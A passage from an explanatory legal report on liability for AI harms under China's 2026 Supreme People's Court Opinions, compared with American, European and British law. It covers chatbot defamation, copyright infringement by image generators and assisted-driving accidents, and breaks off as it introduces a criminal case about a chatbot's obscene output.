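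The ruling places no special burden on people who write with AI, because a person who copied the same claims from the same articles by hand would have faced much the same questions. But a tool's search results do not replace the user's own check. The agency sued only the user, so the court did not consider whether the provider should share the cost.

### How the 2026 Opinions define fault

Article 3 of the 2026 Opinions makes fault the default basis for liability, according to the Supreme People's Court's published text. Judges should weigh the setting in which people use the system, its degree of autonomy, the transparency of the technology and the information about it, and the scale of the risk. They should also consider what developers and providers did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. For users, they should consider how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

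Baidu's argument that nobody could have predicted the answer about the lawyer Li would have carried limited weight, because the article mentions foresight only for users. The list is open, however, so judges may consider foresight for providers too. The precautions available to Baidu were more directly relevant. Although Baidu could not predict the specific statement about Li, it could predict that its system would sometimes confuse people with the same name.

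Article 3 does not specify whether greater autonomy counts for or against the user or provider. If an AI agent chooses its own steps, its user has less control, which is a reason to hold the user to a lower standard. The provider may also find the agent harder to predict, and will argue that this reduces its own fault. But a provider should probably take more precautions when it releases a more autonomous system, because it chose to release the system and nobody else can test it as thoroughly.

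### The notice rule

Article 7 covers generated content that injures reputation, privacy or similar personal rights. It draws on the notice rule in Article 1195 of the Civil Code, which lawmakers wrote for websites that store users' posts. The injured person notifies the provider, with initial evidence and proof of identity. If the provider does not promptly stop generating the content or take other necessary measures, it is liable for the harm.

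The law professor Sun Haoliang explains that the old rule needed changing because a website can delete a post at a particular address, but a chatbot's output does not exist until somebody asks for it. A notice to an AI provider therefore does not need a web address, and the provider has to prevent future output instead of deleting a page. In Beijing News's *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026), Zhou Jiahai, who heads the Supreme People's Court's Research Office, justifies waiting until a notice arrives on the grounds that providers cannot know in advance what users will type, and cannot predict, review and block every item in an enormous volume of output.

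The comparison with a website is imperfect because a website does not write the posts it stores. The Nanjing judges relied on this difference when they held Baidu responsible for content it produced. Under Article 7, much would depend on when Li complained. People's Court Daily reported that he sent Baidu a lawyer's letter after finding the false answer and that Baidu did nothing. On that account, Baidu would be liable. Red Star News, citing the judgment, dated the letter to 27 September, three days before the false answer appeared. If so, the letter could only have concerned the search suggestions, which the courts found lawful, and Li would need to show that Baidu ignored a later complaint.

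He might also win without having notified the provider. Article 7 states when a provider is liable after a notice, but it does not rule out liability before one. People's Court Daily reported that the Supreme People's Court's adjudication committee held that companies cannot take the profits without the responsibility. The committee did not rule out applying Article 1197 of the Civil Code, under which an online service is jointly liable if it knew or should have known that a user was infringing someone's rights and did nothing. That article covers wrongs by users, so a court would have to interpret it broadly to apply it to a hallucination that nobody intended.

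A user who asks a chatbot to write a news report falsely accusing a named colleague of taking bribes is liable for the harm under Article 7. After a notice, the provider must also block the instructions that produce such reports. If it fails to act, the injured person can claim against both, and under Article 1195 the provider shares liability for the additional harm its inaction caused. A user who asks an honest question and receives a false answer has not induced it. Li's exchange with Baidu over the search terms shows how the parties could dispute whether a user induced a false answer, particularly when the provider suggested the question.

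A provider that receives a notice may also block too much. In September 2026 a Red Star News reporter asked Baidu's AI system who the lawyer Li Xiaoliang was, and it found no relevant content, although it answered questions about other lawyers. Li complained that the block affected him and everyone who shared his name, and he was considering another lawsuit. Removing a name is cheaper for a company than correcting what its system generates about the person. Article 7 requires the provider to stop the infringing content but does not require it to block all information about the person.

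Article 8 lets the victim ask a court to order an immediate stop when waiting would cause irreparable harm. The Civil Code already allowed such orders, and the Supreme People's Court has now explained how to use them against AI output.

### What remains under strict liability

The Opinions have a separate article on AI products. According to Sun, it covers AI in physical form that directly affects people's safety and property, such as self-driving cars. The same reasoning should cover a warehouse robot that crushes a worker's hand. The worker would still have to prove a defect. To decide whether the product was defective, judges should consider its nature and purpose, its ability to learn, and how much control the user had.

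The ability to learn matters because the Product Quality Law exempts a manufacturer from liability if the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence might cover a robot that learned a dangerous habit in the customer's warehouse, but not if the judge treats the capacity to learn such habits as the defect, since the robot already had that capacity when it was sold. The 2024 article on product liability also proposes limiting the defence that science could not have discovered a defect at the time, partly by requiring manufacturers to keep monitoring products they have sold.

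Providers of generative AI are normally liable only if they were at fault, even when the AI gives medical or financial advice. In Sun's reading, a riskier use raises the provider's duty of care but does not change the basis of liability. This matches the Hangzhou court's approach. Under it, a patient who takes a wrong dose recommended by a chatbot must still show that the company was careless.

Physical form is an awkward dividing line between products and services. Suppose a talking toy runs on a language model. If its battery burns a child, the manufacturer is strictly liable. If the toy tells the child to push a coin into a socket, the harm comes from information, but the information comes from a physical object the parents bought. The same model giving the same advice on a tablet would probably be a service. Product liability seems better for the toy, because the manufacturer chose the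 model and sold the toy with it for children to use.

### Whether fault is the right default

The legal argument for requiring fault is that no statute imposes stricter liability for chatbots in general. The economic argument is that heavier liability could discourage innovation. The Supreme People's Court holds this view, as does Shen Weixing, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for intelligent rule of law and was interviewed on state television in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026).

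The treatment of Li's name suggests another reason, which is that a company that had to pay for every false statement, however careful it had been, might refuse to answer any questions about named people. Users would then lose much accurate information, and smaller companies, which could least afford the claims, might leave the market.

One argument against requiring proof of fault is that the claimant has to show what the company should have done differently, while the company holds the training records, test results and logs. Li could rely on a screenshot because the mistake was obvious. A patient harmed by a wrong dose might need to know whether the company's tests had shown that the model confused two drugs, and whether anyone had acted on the result.

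The Supreme People's Court relies on procedural rules to deal with evidence that a party cannot obtain. Judges can collect or preserve such evidence, and must call on technical specialists where a case requires it. If a company controls a record and withholds it without good reason, the judge may accept what the other side claims it contains. The rule gives companies a strong reason to cooperate, but it helps less if the claimant does not know which record to ask for, or if the company never ran the test that would have exposed the problem.

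A claimant like Li may also be able to rely on the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 3 of the Opinions preserves presumed fault where a statute provides for it, and this law presumes fault when a company mishandles personal information. It also requires companies to avoid harming people through inaccurate information about them. Li could argue that attaching a false conviction to his name and photograph broke this duty, so that Baidu had to prove it was not at fault. The argument is untested in the reported rulings, but it needs no new legislation.

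Changing the basis of liability would not solve the problem of small awards. Li spent well over a year in litigation and received only a letter. Chen Kun, a law professor at Nanjing University quoted in Legal Daily, praises the ruling for leaving AI companies room to correct mistakes, and contrasts it with the large awards he sees abroad. He overstates the contrast for false statements, since the claimant in the best-known American case received nothing.

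### False statements in American and German courts

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving an American gun-rights group. It generated a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the group's money. Riehl soon found that the claim was untrue and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the state trial court ruled for the company without a trial.

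The judge held that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and had told Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, since it had worked to reduce errors and warned users about those that remained. In her view, releasing a system that sometimes makes mistakes was not negligent in itself. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual loss.

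This reasoning resembles the Hangzhou court's in relying on warnings and reasonable precautions. It is harder to reconcile with the Nanjing rulings, although the facts differ. Only one person received the false account of Walters, and he did not believe it, whereas Baidu displayed the answer about Li on a public search page, beside his photograph. A Chinese claimant would probably also lose on Walters's facts, because nobody thought less of Walters. Li might have struggled to obtain anything in an American court without proof of loss, since American judges do not normally order apologies.

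The regional court in Hamburg, Germany, was stricter. In September 2025 it issued an interim order against xAI after the company's chatbot, Grok, generated a false statement that public money funded Campact, a campaign group. The court treated the statement as xAI's own, much as the Nanjing judges treated Baidu's answer. An interim order only stops the conduct, so it departs less from fault-based compensation than it may seem.

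### When a chatbot is a product abroad

American courts have begun to consider whether a chatbot is a product, mostly in cases about injury rather than reputation. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app let users talk with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where her claims concerned its design, such as the lack of effective age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered this distinction.

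This is more precise than the Hangzhou approach, which put the whole chatbot in one category. Claimants can also sue over a design under ordinary negligence law. Comparing American law with the Opinions, Zhao notes that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user.

The European Union has settled the point the Hangzhou judges relied on through legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, including software used over the internet, so a company cannot avoid the directive by calling its AI system a service. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty in proving a defect can ask the court to presume one if a defect is likely. A company that withholds evidence after a court order also faces that presumption.

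The directive would not have helped Li, however. It compensates for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for injury to reputation. It also excludes information as such. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by an Austrian newspaper reader who had a toxic skin reaction after following printed advice to leave grated horseradish on her foot for two to five hours. The advice should have said minutes, but the court held that this error alone did not make the newspaper defective. A company whose chatbot gives the same advice will probably cite that case. The claimant will reply that the fault lies in the software that generated the advice, and courts will have to decide whether to treat the claim as one about information or about software.

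### Two attempts to go further

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, required them to presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People in Li's position in the EU therefore still depend on national law. China's rule on withheld records does part of what the proposal would have done, but Chinese claimants get no general presumption that fault caused the harm.

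The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would move further from fault-based liability. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The liability wording fits an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer better than a chatbot that generates a false sentence. A claimant like Walters would first have to persuade a court that generating text about him was an action against him.

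## Who is the copier when an AI service reproduces a protected character

A generated picture can infringe copyright even if nobody involved meant to copy anything. Chinese law protects the design of Ultraman, the silver-and-red giant from a Japanese television series, as a work of fine art. A user who types his name into an image generator may get a picture similar enough to that design to infringe. The user supplied the name but did not draw the picture. The provider ran the software, probably without knowing about the request. The developer, which may be another company, trained the model on pictures that almost certainly included Ultraman, but had no dealings with this user.

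The dispute resembles the one over authorship. If the user's choices determine the picture, as the Beijing judges found in Li v Liu, those choices also make the user the copier when the picture reproduces someone else's character. If the model determines the details, the companies behind it have a larger part in the copying. A user who enters a one-word prompt has little claim to authorship, and by the same logic there is little reason to put all the blame on that user.

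### Ultraman in Guangzhou

A Shanghai company with the exclusive licence for Ultraman in China sued a website operator that offered an AI chat and image generator but had not trained the model itself. Prompts containing the name Ultraman produced pictures of the character. According to the law firm Linklaters, the Guangzhou Internet Court found that some pictures infringed the right of reproduction because they were identical or substantially similar to the originals, and that others infringed the right of adaptation because they kept parts of the original design and added new features.

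On 8 February 2024 the court held the operator directly liable. It ordered the operator to adopt technical measures to stop users generating infringing pictures and to pay 10,000 yuan (about 1,400 US dollars), including the claimant's expenses (Ma, Xu and Wu 2026, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*).

The judges found infringement from the pictures alone, without asking what the operator knew or could control, or what the user had contributed. Ran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *China GenAI Litigation Update*, therefore read the ruling as a possible case of strict liability, but note that the judges did consider fault when they set the damages. Considering fault only at that stage is consistent with Chinese law, under which courts can generally order someone to stop an infringement without finding fault, but normally must find it to award compensation.

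The operator was clearly at fault because it had no complaint channel, its terms did not remind users to respect other people's intellectual property, and it did not prominently label the pictures as AI output. Of the three missing measures, only a complaint channel would have helped the character's owner much. With a label, viewers would know that a machine made the picture, but it would still be a copy.

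### Add-on models in Hangzhou

The same claimant then sued a Hangzhou company whose platform, Tentacle AI, let users generate pictures and train models. The platform offered open-source base models made by others, which users could extend with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) models, the kind of small add-on that Li had used for his portrait. Training a LoRA model leaves the base model's numerical settings unchanged and produces a small file of corrections to them. Anyone who loads that file with the base model gets pictures with the look or character it was trained on.

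On Tentacle AI, users had uploaded Ultraman pictures, chosen a base model, adjusted the parameters and published the resulting add-on. Its cover and sample pictures resembled the character. Other users could apply the add-on to make more pictures and publish, download or share them.

The company argued that it merely hosted what users made and could rely on the safe harbour that protects online services under the notice rule. In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court accepted part of this argument. The judges found no direct infringement, since users had determined the content and its audience, and the company had neither uploaded the reference pictures nor published the infringing ones. They also found no evidence that the company had conspired with users, and held that it had no general duty to screen everything in advance.

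The company was nevertheless liable for contributory infringement, which means helping someone else to infringe. The judges weighed the nature of the service, the fame of the character, how obvious the infringement was, how widely it could spread, how the company made money, and whether it had taken reasonable precautions. They concluded that the company should have known about the infringement and could have acted but did not. It had to delete the published Ultraman pictures and add-ons, prevent new ones and pay 30,000 yuan. The claimant had asked for 300,000, according to YaoWang's *News Release* (2025).

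The judges rejected the claimant's unfair competition claim because the platform's business model aimed to widen the uses of generative AI and did not breach commercial ethics. They also declined to order the deletion of all Ultraman material, since users might keep pictures for study, research or private enjoyment without publishing them. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024.

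That second refusal shows a difference between the two theories of liability. A company can contribute to an infringement only if somebody else has infringed. The Hangzhou users had infringed by publishing their pictures and add-ons. But if a thousand people each generate an Ultraman for their own bedroom wall, their copying may be lawful private use, and the owner would then have little basis for holding the company liable under the Hangzhou approach. The Guangzhou approach treats the company as the copier, so the company's liability does not depend on whether the users infringed.

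### Medusa in Shanghai

The facts of the Shanghai case were close to those in Hangzhou, but the platform won. A user uploaded pictures of Medusa, a character in the Chinese animated series *Fights Break Sphere*, to an image platform and used its training tool to make an add-on model. The user published the model, which let other people generate pictures of the character from various prompts.

On 3 November 2025 the Jinshan District Court held that the user had directly infringed the rights of reproduction and online communication. It cleared the platform of direct infringement and found that the platform had met its duty of care. Binxin Li and colleagues attribute this to the platform's complaint mechanism, the intellectual property clauses in its user agreement, and the lack of evidence of fault. MLex reported in *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training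 case* (2026) that a Shanghai court upheld the finding against the user and the decision to clear the platform.

| | Guangzhou | Hangzhou | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Ultraman | Ultraman | Medusa |
| Who did the training | An outside developer | Users, with the platform's tools | A user, with the platform's tools |
| Precautions | No complaint channel, warnings about intellectual property or prominent labels | Too few, although the company could have done more | Complaint channel and clauses in the user agreement |
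| Who was liable | Provider, as direct infringer | Platform, for contributing to users' infringement | User, as direct infringer; platform cleared |
| Payment | 10,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan | Not given in the law firms' summaries |

### What moved responsibility

Control over training best explains whom the judges treated as the direct copier. In Hangzhou and Shanghai, users chose the pictures used to train the add-on to draw the character. In Guangzhou, the user typed a name, and a model that the operator had put on its website produced the character. Binxin Li and colleagues derive from the three cases the general principle that a platform is not directly liable for what users generate unless it supplies infringing training data, directly controls the generation or colludes with users.

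The Guangzhou ruling does not fit this principle well, because an outside developer had trained the model. The best defence of the result is that the operator chose the model, offered it to the public and could filter its output, while the user contributed almost nothing. If the claimant had also sued the developer, the court would have faced the harder question of how to divide responsibility between the two companies.

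Precautions matter later, when judges decide whether a platform is liable for its users' infringement. They seem to explain much of the difference between the Hangzhou and Shanghai rulings, but the Shanghai standard looks undemanding. A clause telling users not to infringe is easy to add and probably stops few of them. A complaint channel helps only after the copyright owner has found the copies. If those two measures are always enough, platforms have little reason to look for obvious infringements themselves.

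The character's name may also have made a difference, though the summaries do not give this as a reason. An add-on called "Ultraman" almost certainly depicts the protected character, so a platform could find it with a simple title search. "Medusa" is also a figure from Greek myth whom anyone may draw, so blocking the word would block many lawful pictures. A reviewer who did not know the animated series might also see nothing wrong with the add-on. The Hangzhou court listed the fame of the work and the obviousness of the infringement as factors, and both weigh more heavily against the platform in the Ultraman case than in the Medusa case.

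Profit explains the results less well. The Hangzhou judges counted the platform's business model against it, but platforms that offer image tools to the public are usually businesses, so this factor will rarely distinguish one from another. It would distinguish a company from a hobbyist who shares an AI model for free.

When neither the owner's loss nor the infringer's profit can be established, the Copyright Law lets judges award between 500 and 5 million yuan. Both Ultraman awards are near the bottom of that range, and each includes the claimant's expenses. For a company with many users, the order to prevent further copies is likely to cost more than the damages. Filters are also imperfect, because a user can leave out the character's name and ask for a silver-and-red giant with a glowing light on his chest.

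### How the 2026 Opinions divide responsibility

Article 12 of the 2026 Opinions rules out blaming the machine and bases each party's responsibility on its ability to control the output and its duty of care. According to Meng's report of the press conference, Judge Li Jian said the considerations include the technology and business model, each party's role in generating the content, who "fed" the model its training data, what precautions the parties took and how much they profited. Judges then decide whether each party was at fault, and how seriously, and divide liability accordingly.

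These are largely the considerations from the Hangzhou judgment, with more weight on the source of the training data. Under them, a court could no longer award damages against a provider simply because its service produced an infringing picture. The Guangzhou operator would probably still have to pay, because it had neglected basic precautions, but it could now argue that the developer should bear part of the loss. The general principles in Article 2 of the Supreme People's Court's published text support that kind of distinction. Under them, judges are to consider how general and specialised models, and open and closed ones, differ in how much the parties can control them and how far the risks spread.

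A user who knew or should have known of an earlier work, and uses AI to generate something substantially similar, infringes unless an exception such as fair use applies. Typing "Ultraman" is good evidence of knowledge. Someone who asks for "a giant hero fighting a monster over a city" and gets Ultraman may never have heard of him, so the provider and the developer are the more natural defendants.

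### The duty to produce training records

Copyright law allows two people to draw similar characters independently, so the owner of a character normally has to show that the defendant had access to it. A judge can often infer an illustrator's access from the character's fame, but for an AI model the evidence is in the training data, which only the developer can inspect.

The Opinions therefore divide the burden of proof. The owner must provide initial evidence that the service generated the picture and that it is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence of its training data's sources, how it trained the model and how the model operates, with scientific support where necessary. Xiao Youdan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told An Ranran that this was the article's most groundbreaking feature because it lets courts look inside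 the black box.

Training records are unlikely to help a developer whose model draws a famous character on request. The duty matters more for obscure works, where a developer might be able to show that the picture was never in its data. The rule has two practical limits. A provider that rents a model from another company has no training records of its own, so it needs a contract that obliges the developer to supply them. A developer may also prefer to lose a claim worth 10,000 yuan than to reveal a dataset that could invite hundreds more claims. The Opinions leave open whether the training itself was lawful.

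### Free open-source code

Article 13 covers people who publish AI software under open-source licences, which let others use and modify it. Judges should consider the type of licence, its restrictions, the publisher's safety and compliance measures and how much the publisher has disclosed, and should grant an appropriate exemption from liability. A more specific provision covers people who offer code modules for AI development free of charge and openly describe their functions and safety risks. If someone else uses such a module in a way that infringes, a court may find the publisher not liable.

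According to An Ranran, the drafters reasoned that these publishers should owe a lower duty of care because they earn nothing from the licence and usually cannot control what others do with the code. The argument is convincing for a programmer who publishes an image-resizing tool, but a model is a harder case because its publisher controlled the training. The publisher cannot control later users either, but a model trained to draw Ultraman will do so for everyone who downloads it.

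The provision refers to "some of the code modules" needed for AI software, which does not clearly include a trained model. An add-on like the Medusa model should not qualify even if its maker gives it away, because its purpose is to reproduce the character and its maker chose the training pictures. The developer of the general base model has a much better claim to relief, at least for generated pictures that depended on the add-on. In any case, the exemption is discretionary because the provision uses the word "may", so a publisher who meets the conditions can expect leniency but is not entitled to it.

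### Rulings in Munich and London, and a lawsuit in Los Angeles

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs, largely word for word, in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. In November 2025 the regional court in Munich rejected this argument and treated OpenAI as the party that had reproduced the lyrics, because the requests were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and ran the models. The judgment was open to appeal. The case involved songs rather than characters, but the court's reasoning is close to that in the Guangzhou case and has a firmer basis, because OpenAI had trained the models itself.

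The Munich court also held that the models contained copies of the lyrics. On that view, the developer has copied a work before any user types a prompt.

The High Court in London took a different view of models that month. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The judge held that the model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's photographs. She did not rule on whether its output infringed copyright, because Getty had dropped that claim during the trial after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced Getty's examples. She found limited trade mark infringement, because some generated pictures carried versions of Getty's watermarks. Stability blamed the users, but she held the company responsible because it had controlled the pictures used in training. Her reasoning resembles the Chinese courts' emphasis on who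 supplied the data, though it concerned trade marks rather than copyright.

In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a federal court in Los Angeles over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek. They claim that Midjourney itself copies the characters, which is roughly the Guangzhou theory, or failing that, that it is liable for its users' copying, which is roughly the Hangzhou theory. Midjourney relies on fair use. It may also benefit from American rulings that treat the person whose deliberate act made the copy as the copier. In 2008 an appeal court in New York held that customers of a cable company, not the company, made the copies when they recorded programmes on its remote servers. The studios can answer that a recorder stores whatever it receives, whereas Midjourney's model can draw Darth Vader only because the company trained it on pictures of him. By the end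 of 2025 the court had not ruled on who makes the copies.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery brought a similar case in September 2025 against MiniMax, a Chinese company whose Hailuo AI service generates videos. MiniMax develops its own models and runs the service, so it cannot shift responsibility to an outside developer, as the Guangzhou operator might have tried to.

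## Drivers and crimes: who answers when a machine acts

In the copyright cases, judges mostly looked for whoever controlled the output. Liability in Chinese traffic law also depends on control, and the national standard grades how much of it a car can take over on six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and adjusts its speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, such as on a motorway in good weather, but the person in the driving seat has to be ready to take over. At Level 4 the system still drives only under set conditions, but nobody has to be ready to take over. At Level 5 it can drive without limiting conditions.

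Driving systems below Level 3 count as assistance. According to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026), 70.5 per cent of passenger vehicles this year have Level 2 functions, while the first Level 3 cars have only begun to operate in designated areas. The disputes that reach Chinese courts therefore mostly involve drivers who trusted an assistance system too much.

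### The man asleep in the passenger seat

In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published its first guiding cases on road-safety crimes, one of which concerned a man named Wang. According to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026), Wang had been drinking when he switched on his car's assisted driving. An illegally fitted device let the car run without effective human supervision, and he moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The car stopped near his destination, blocking the road, and passers-by found him and called the police. The trial court convicted him of dangerous driving, sentenced him to one month and 15 days' detention and fined him 4,000 yuan (about 580 US dollars).

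The offence covers anyone who drives on the road while drunk, even if nobody gets hurt. Wei Zhezhe (2026), in *辅助驾驶，车主不能免责！*, gives the rule that prevents drivers from arguing that the car was driving: an assistance system cannot replace the driver, and the person who activates it is still performing the driving task. Someone who uses an accessory to evade the system's monitoring is liable as the driver even when outside the driving seat.

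It is a stretch to say that a sleeping passenger was performing the driving task. A better reason for the result is that Wang put the car on the road and bypassed the safeguard that would have required his attention. Level 2 systems are safe only if somebody is watching, so a person who arranges for nobody to watch creates the danger.

The rule determines who the driver is, but it does not create an offence. A sober person asleep in the passenger seat would also count as the driver, yet the crime of dangerous driving covers only certain conduct, such as drunk driving and street racing. Unless there was a serious crash, that person would normally face only traffic penalties.

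Lower courts will have many chances to refer to Wang's case, since they accepted more than 230,000 dangerous-driving cases in 2025. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported a case with worse consequences than Wang's, in which Duan, a drunk driver from Jiangsu province, switched on driver assistance on a motorway and fell asleep. The car covered more than 100 kilometres before it stopped in a traffic lane and caused a collision that injured several people. Duan had to pay compensation but received the same sentence as Wang, who had hurt nobody.

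### When the car and the driver are both at fault

Treating the person as the driver could make it too easy for manufacturers to avoid liability. Some assistance systems switch off about a second before a collision and tell the driver to take over. Because a Level 2 driver is responsible throughout, the manufacturer could argue that a human was in charge at the moment of impact. National Business Daily's *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026), whose title mocks this as passing the buck in the face of danger, expects the 2026 Opinions to end the practice.

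The Opinions leave the driver's duties unchanged but add duties for the manufacturer. If a defect in the vehicle causes an accident, the injured person can claim from the manufacturer or seller. If a defect in a car with driver assistance and the driver's fault together cause the same harm, the injured person can claim from both the driver and the manufacturer or seller. The last-second switch-off used to help manufacturers most in these cases. A court can now ask why the system failed to recognise the obstacle in the preceding ten seconds, whether or not it was still on at the end.

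The combined claim is based on Article 1172 of the Civil Code, which concerns people who separately cause the same harm. Shen Weixing, the Tsinghua professor, explained that each pays according to its degree of responsibility, or an equal amount if the shares can't be determined. A defendant is not liable for the other's share, so if the driver has no money or insurance, the injured person cannot collect the driver's part from the car company.

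The evidence of a defect is usually in the company's computers. The Opinions let a court require manufacturers, sellers and operators to hand over whatever true and complete records of the driving system's actions the case needs. Ji Xuehong, who studies the car industry at North China University of Technology, would go further and put more of the burden of proof on the better-informed side. Complete records can also help a manufacturer by showing that the driver ignored a warning.

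Some companies have sold driver assistance as "self-driving". According to 央视新闻's *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026), buyers have a separate claim under the Opinions if false or misleading descriptions of a car's level of automation harmed their interests. A driver who believed the advertisement still counts as the driver under the Wang rule, but a court dividing the loss might reasonably give the manufacturer a larger share because its advertising encouraged the driver's inattention.

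### The draft Road Traffic Safety Law

The Wang rule no longer makes sense once the system does all the driving. On 25 August 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress began its first reading of a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a new chapter on automated vehicles (Newly Possible hosts the Chinese text). The draft defines an automated vehicle as one that continuously performs the whole driving task in place of the driver under its design operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds and weather the company designed the system for. The ordinary rules still apply to cars with driver assistance, which covers only part of the task, and to automated vehicles with the function switched off.

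Under Article 97 of the draft, if the vehicle breaks a traffic rule while automated driving is active, the authorities deal with the manufacturer or importer. A company that thinks the violation had nothing to do with the automated function has to prove it. The unofficial English translation says that the company "shall handle the matter", which could suggest that it investigates itself, but in the Chinese text the authorities deal with the company.

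The draft specifies who is responsible for a violation without calling either the company or the software the driver. Zhang Li, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, reads the provision as a guarantee that someone will always be held responsible. In Ranran's *自动驾驶将正式入法* (2026), he adds that its main purpose is to make companies improve their products, not simply to punish them.

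The draft sets fines of 50 to 200 yuan for ordinary violations, or up to 500 in serious cases, and leaves the handling of automated vehicles' violations to later rules by the police ministry and other departments. Article 101 probably matters more to a car company than these fines. It requires the authorities to assess the risks of automated systems, and lets them order a company to suspend or withdraw a dangerous system and recall the cars. Repeated minor violations by the same software would be good evidence for such an order.

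Companies must also prevent the function from starting outside its design conditions, train owners, and supply the police with data. Anyone who alters an automated function without permission, or who adds an automated system to a registered car, faces a fine of 20,000 to 50,000 yuan or a multiple of any substantial illegal profit, and the authorities can scrap the car if it cannot be restored. This provision would not clearly cover Wang's accessory, because it deceived an assistance system.

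Zheng Fei, another professor at the university, notes that the draft deals mainly with administrative penalties and leaves the division of civil and criminal liability to other rules. Zhang thinks it may be too early to add manufacturers, operators and software developers to the parties liable for compensation under traffic law. He does want users to have duties, and he would require a Level 3 car to slow down or pull over if the person inside falls asleep. The draft does not settle whether a drunk person may sit behind the wheel while the car drives. The Wang rule does not resolve this question because it concerns driver assistance, but a drunk person is hardly ready to take over.

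The public could comment on the draft until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). Chinese bills normally go through three readings before a vote, and the draft's effective date is still blank.

### One red light, two kinds of car

Suppose a software defect makes a car misread a signal, and the car runs a red light and injures a cyclist who had the right of way. Hua, in the driving seat, was reading messages. After the compulsory insurance has paid, the cyclist still has losses of 300,000 yuan.

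If the car had only driver assistance, Hua was the driver. The police would penalise Hua for the red light, and the cyclist could claim against Hua without knowing anything about software. If the cyclist also proved the defect, he could claim against the manufacturer in the same lawsuit. A judge who thought Hua's inattention slightly more important than the defect might order Hua to pay 180,000 yuan and the manufacturer 120,000. If the judge could not tell how much each had contributed, each would pay 150,000.

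If the cyclist had died, prosecutors could have charged Hua with causing a fatal accident, provided Hua bore full or main responsibility. The defect could then help the defence, because another of the February guiding cases requires judges to examine the actual causes instead of copying the police report. That case concerned a driver whom the police had held responsible because he fled.

If the draft were in force and the car was driving itself within its design conditions, the authorities would deal with the manufacturer for the red light unless it proved that the automated function had nothing to do with the violation. Compensation would be less straightforward because the draft keeps the existing rule that the "motor vehicle side" compensates a blameless cyclist, but does not specify whether that side includes the manufacturer. The cyclist would probably claim from Hua or the car's owner,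 who would try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The cyclist could also sue the manufacturer directly over the defect.

The gap becomes serious if the cyclist was partly to blame, for instance by riding without lights. The draft then reduces his compensation according to his fault, and caps it at ten per cent if the motor vehicle side was not at fault. Hua did nothing wrong by letting an automated car drive. If the software's mistake does not count as fault on the vehicle side, the cyclist would be worse off than if a human driver had hit him, unless he could prove a defect. A court could avoid this by counting the red light against the vehicle side whoever or whatever was driving, but the draft does not require it to.

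If the automated system sounded an alarm and handed control back to Hua one second before the junction, the company could argue that the function was no longer active. Zheng notes that the draft has no rule on how long a handover should last or what the person must do during it. A sensible court would ask when the danger arose and whether anyone could have reacted in the time available.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers the handover from car to driver. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how an authorised car drives itself. The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. That person keeps this immunity for a set transition period after the system asks them to take over. A one-second warning would therefore not make Hua responsible for the driving,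 though Hua would still have to stay fit to drive and keep the car insured.

The British cyclist would not have to prove a software defect to be compensated, because under a 2018 act the insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. The 2024 act also makes it a crime for an authorised company to withhold safety information from the regulator or falsify it, and senior managers can be guilty too. In 2025 the government was aiming to have the whole regime working in the second half of 2027, so Britain may not be far ahead of China in practice.

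The United States is further behind at the national level. In January 2026, two members of Congress released a draft bill that would be the first federal statute dedicated to autonomous vehicle safety, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In June, Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) still described the path to a comprehensive framework as uncertain.

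### The makers of Alien Chat

Criminal law is harder to adapt than traffic penalties because a crime normally requires intent or negligence. A company can already commit certain crimes under Chinese law, but courts look for its intent in the people who run it. The first Chinese prosecution over obscene content generated by a chatbot shows how a court can also look for intent in the people who run software.

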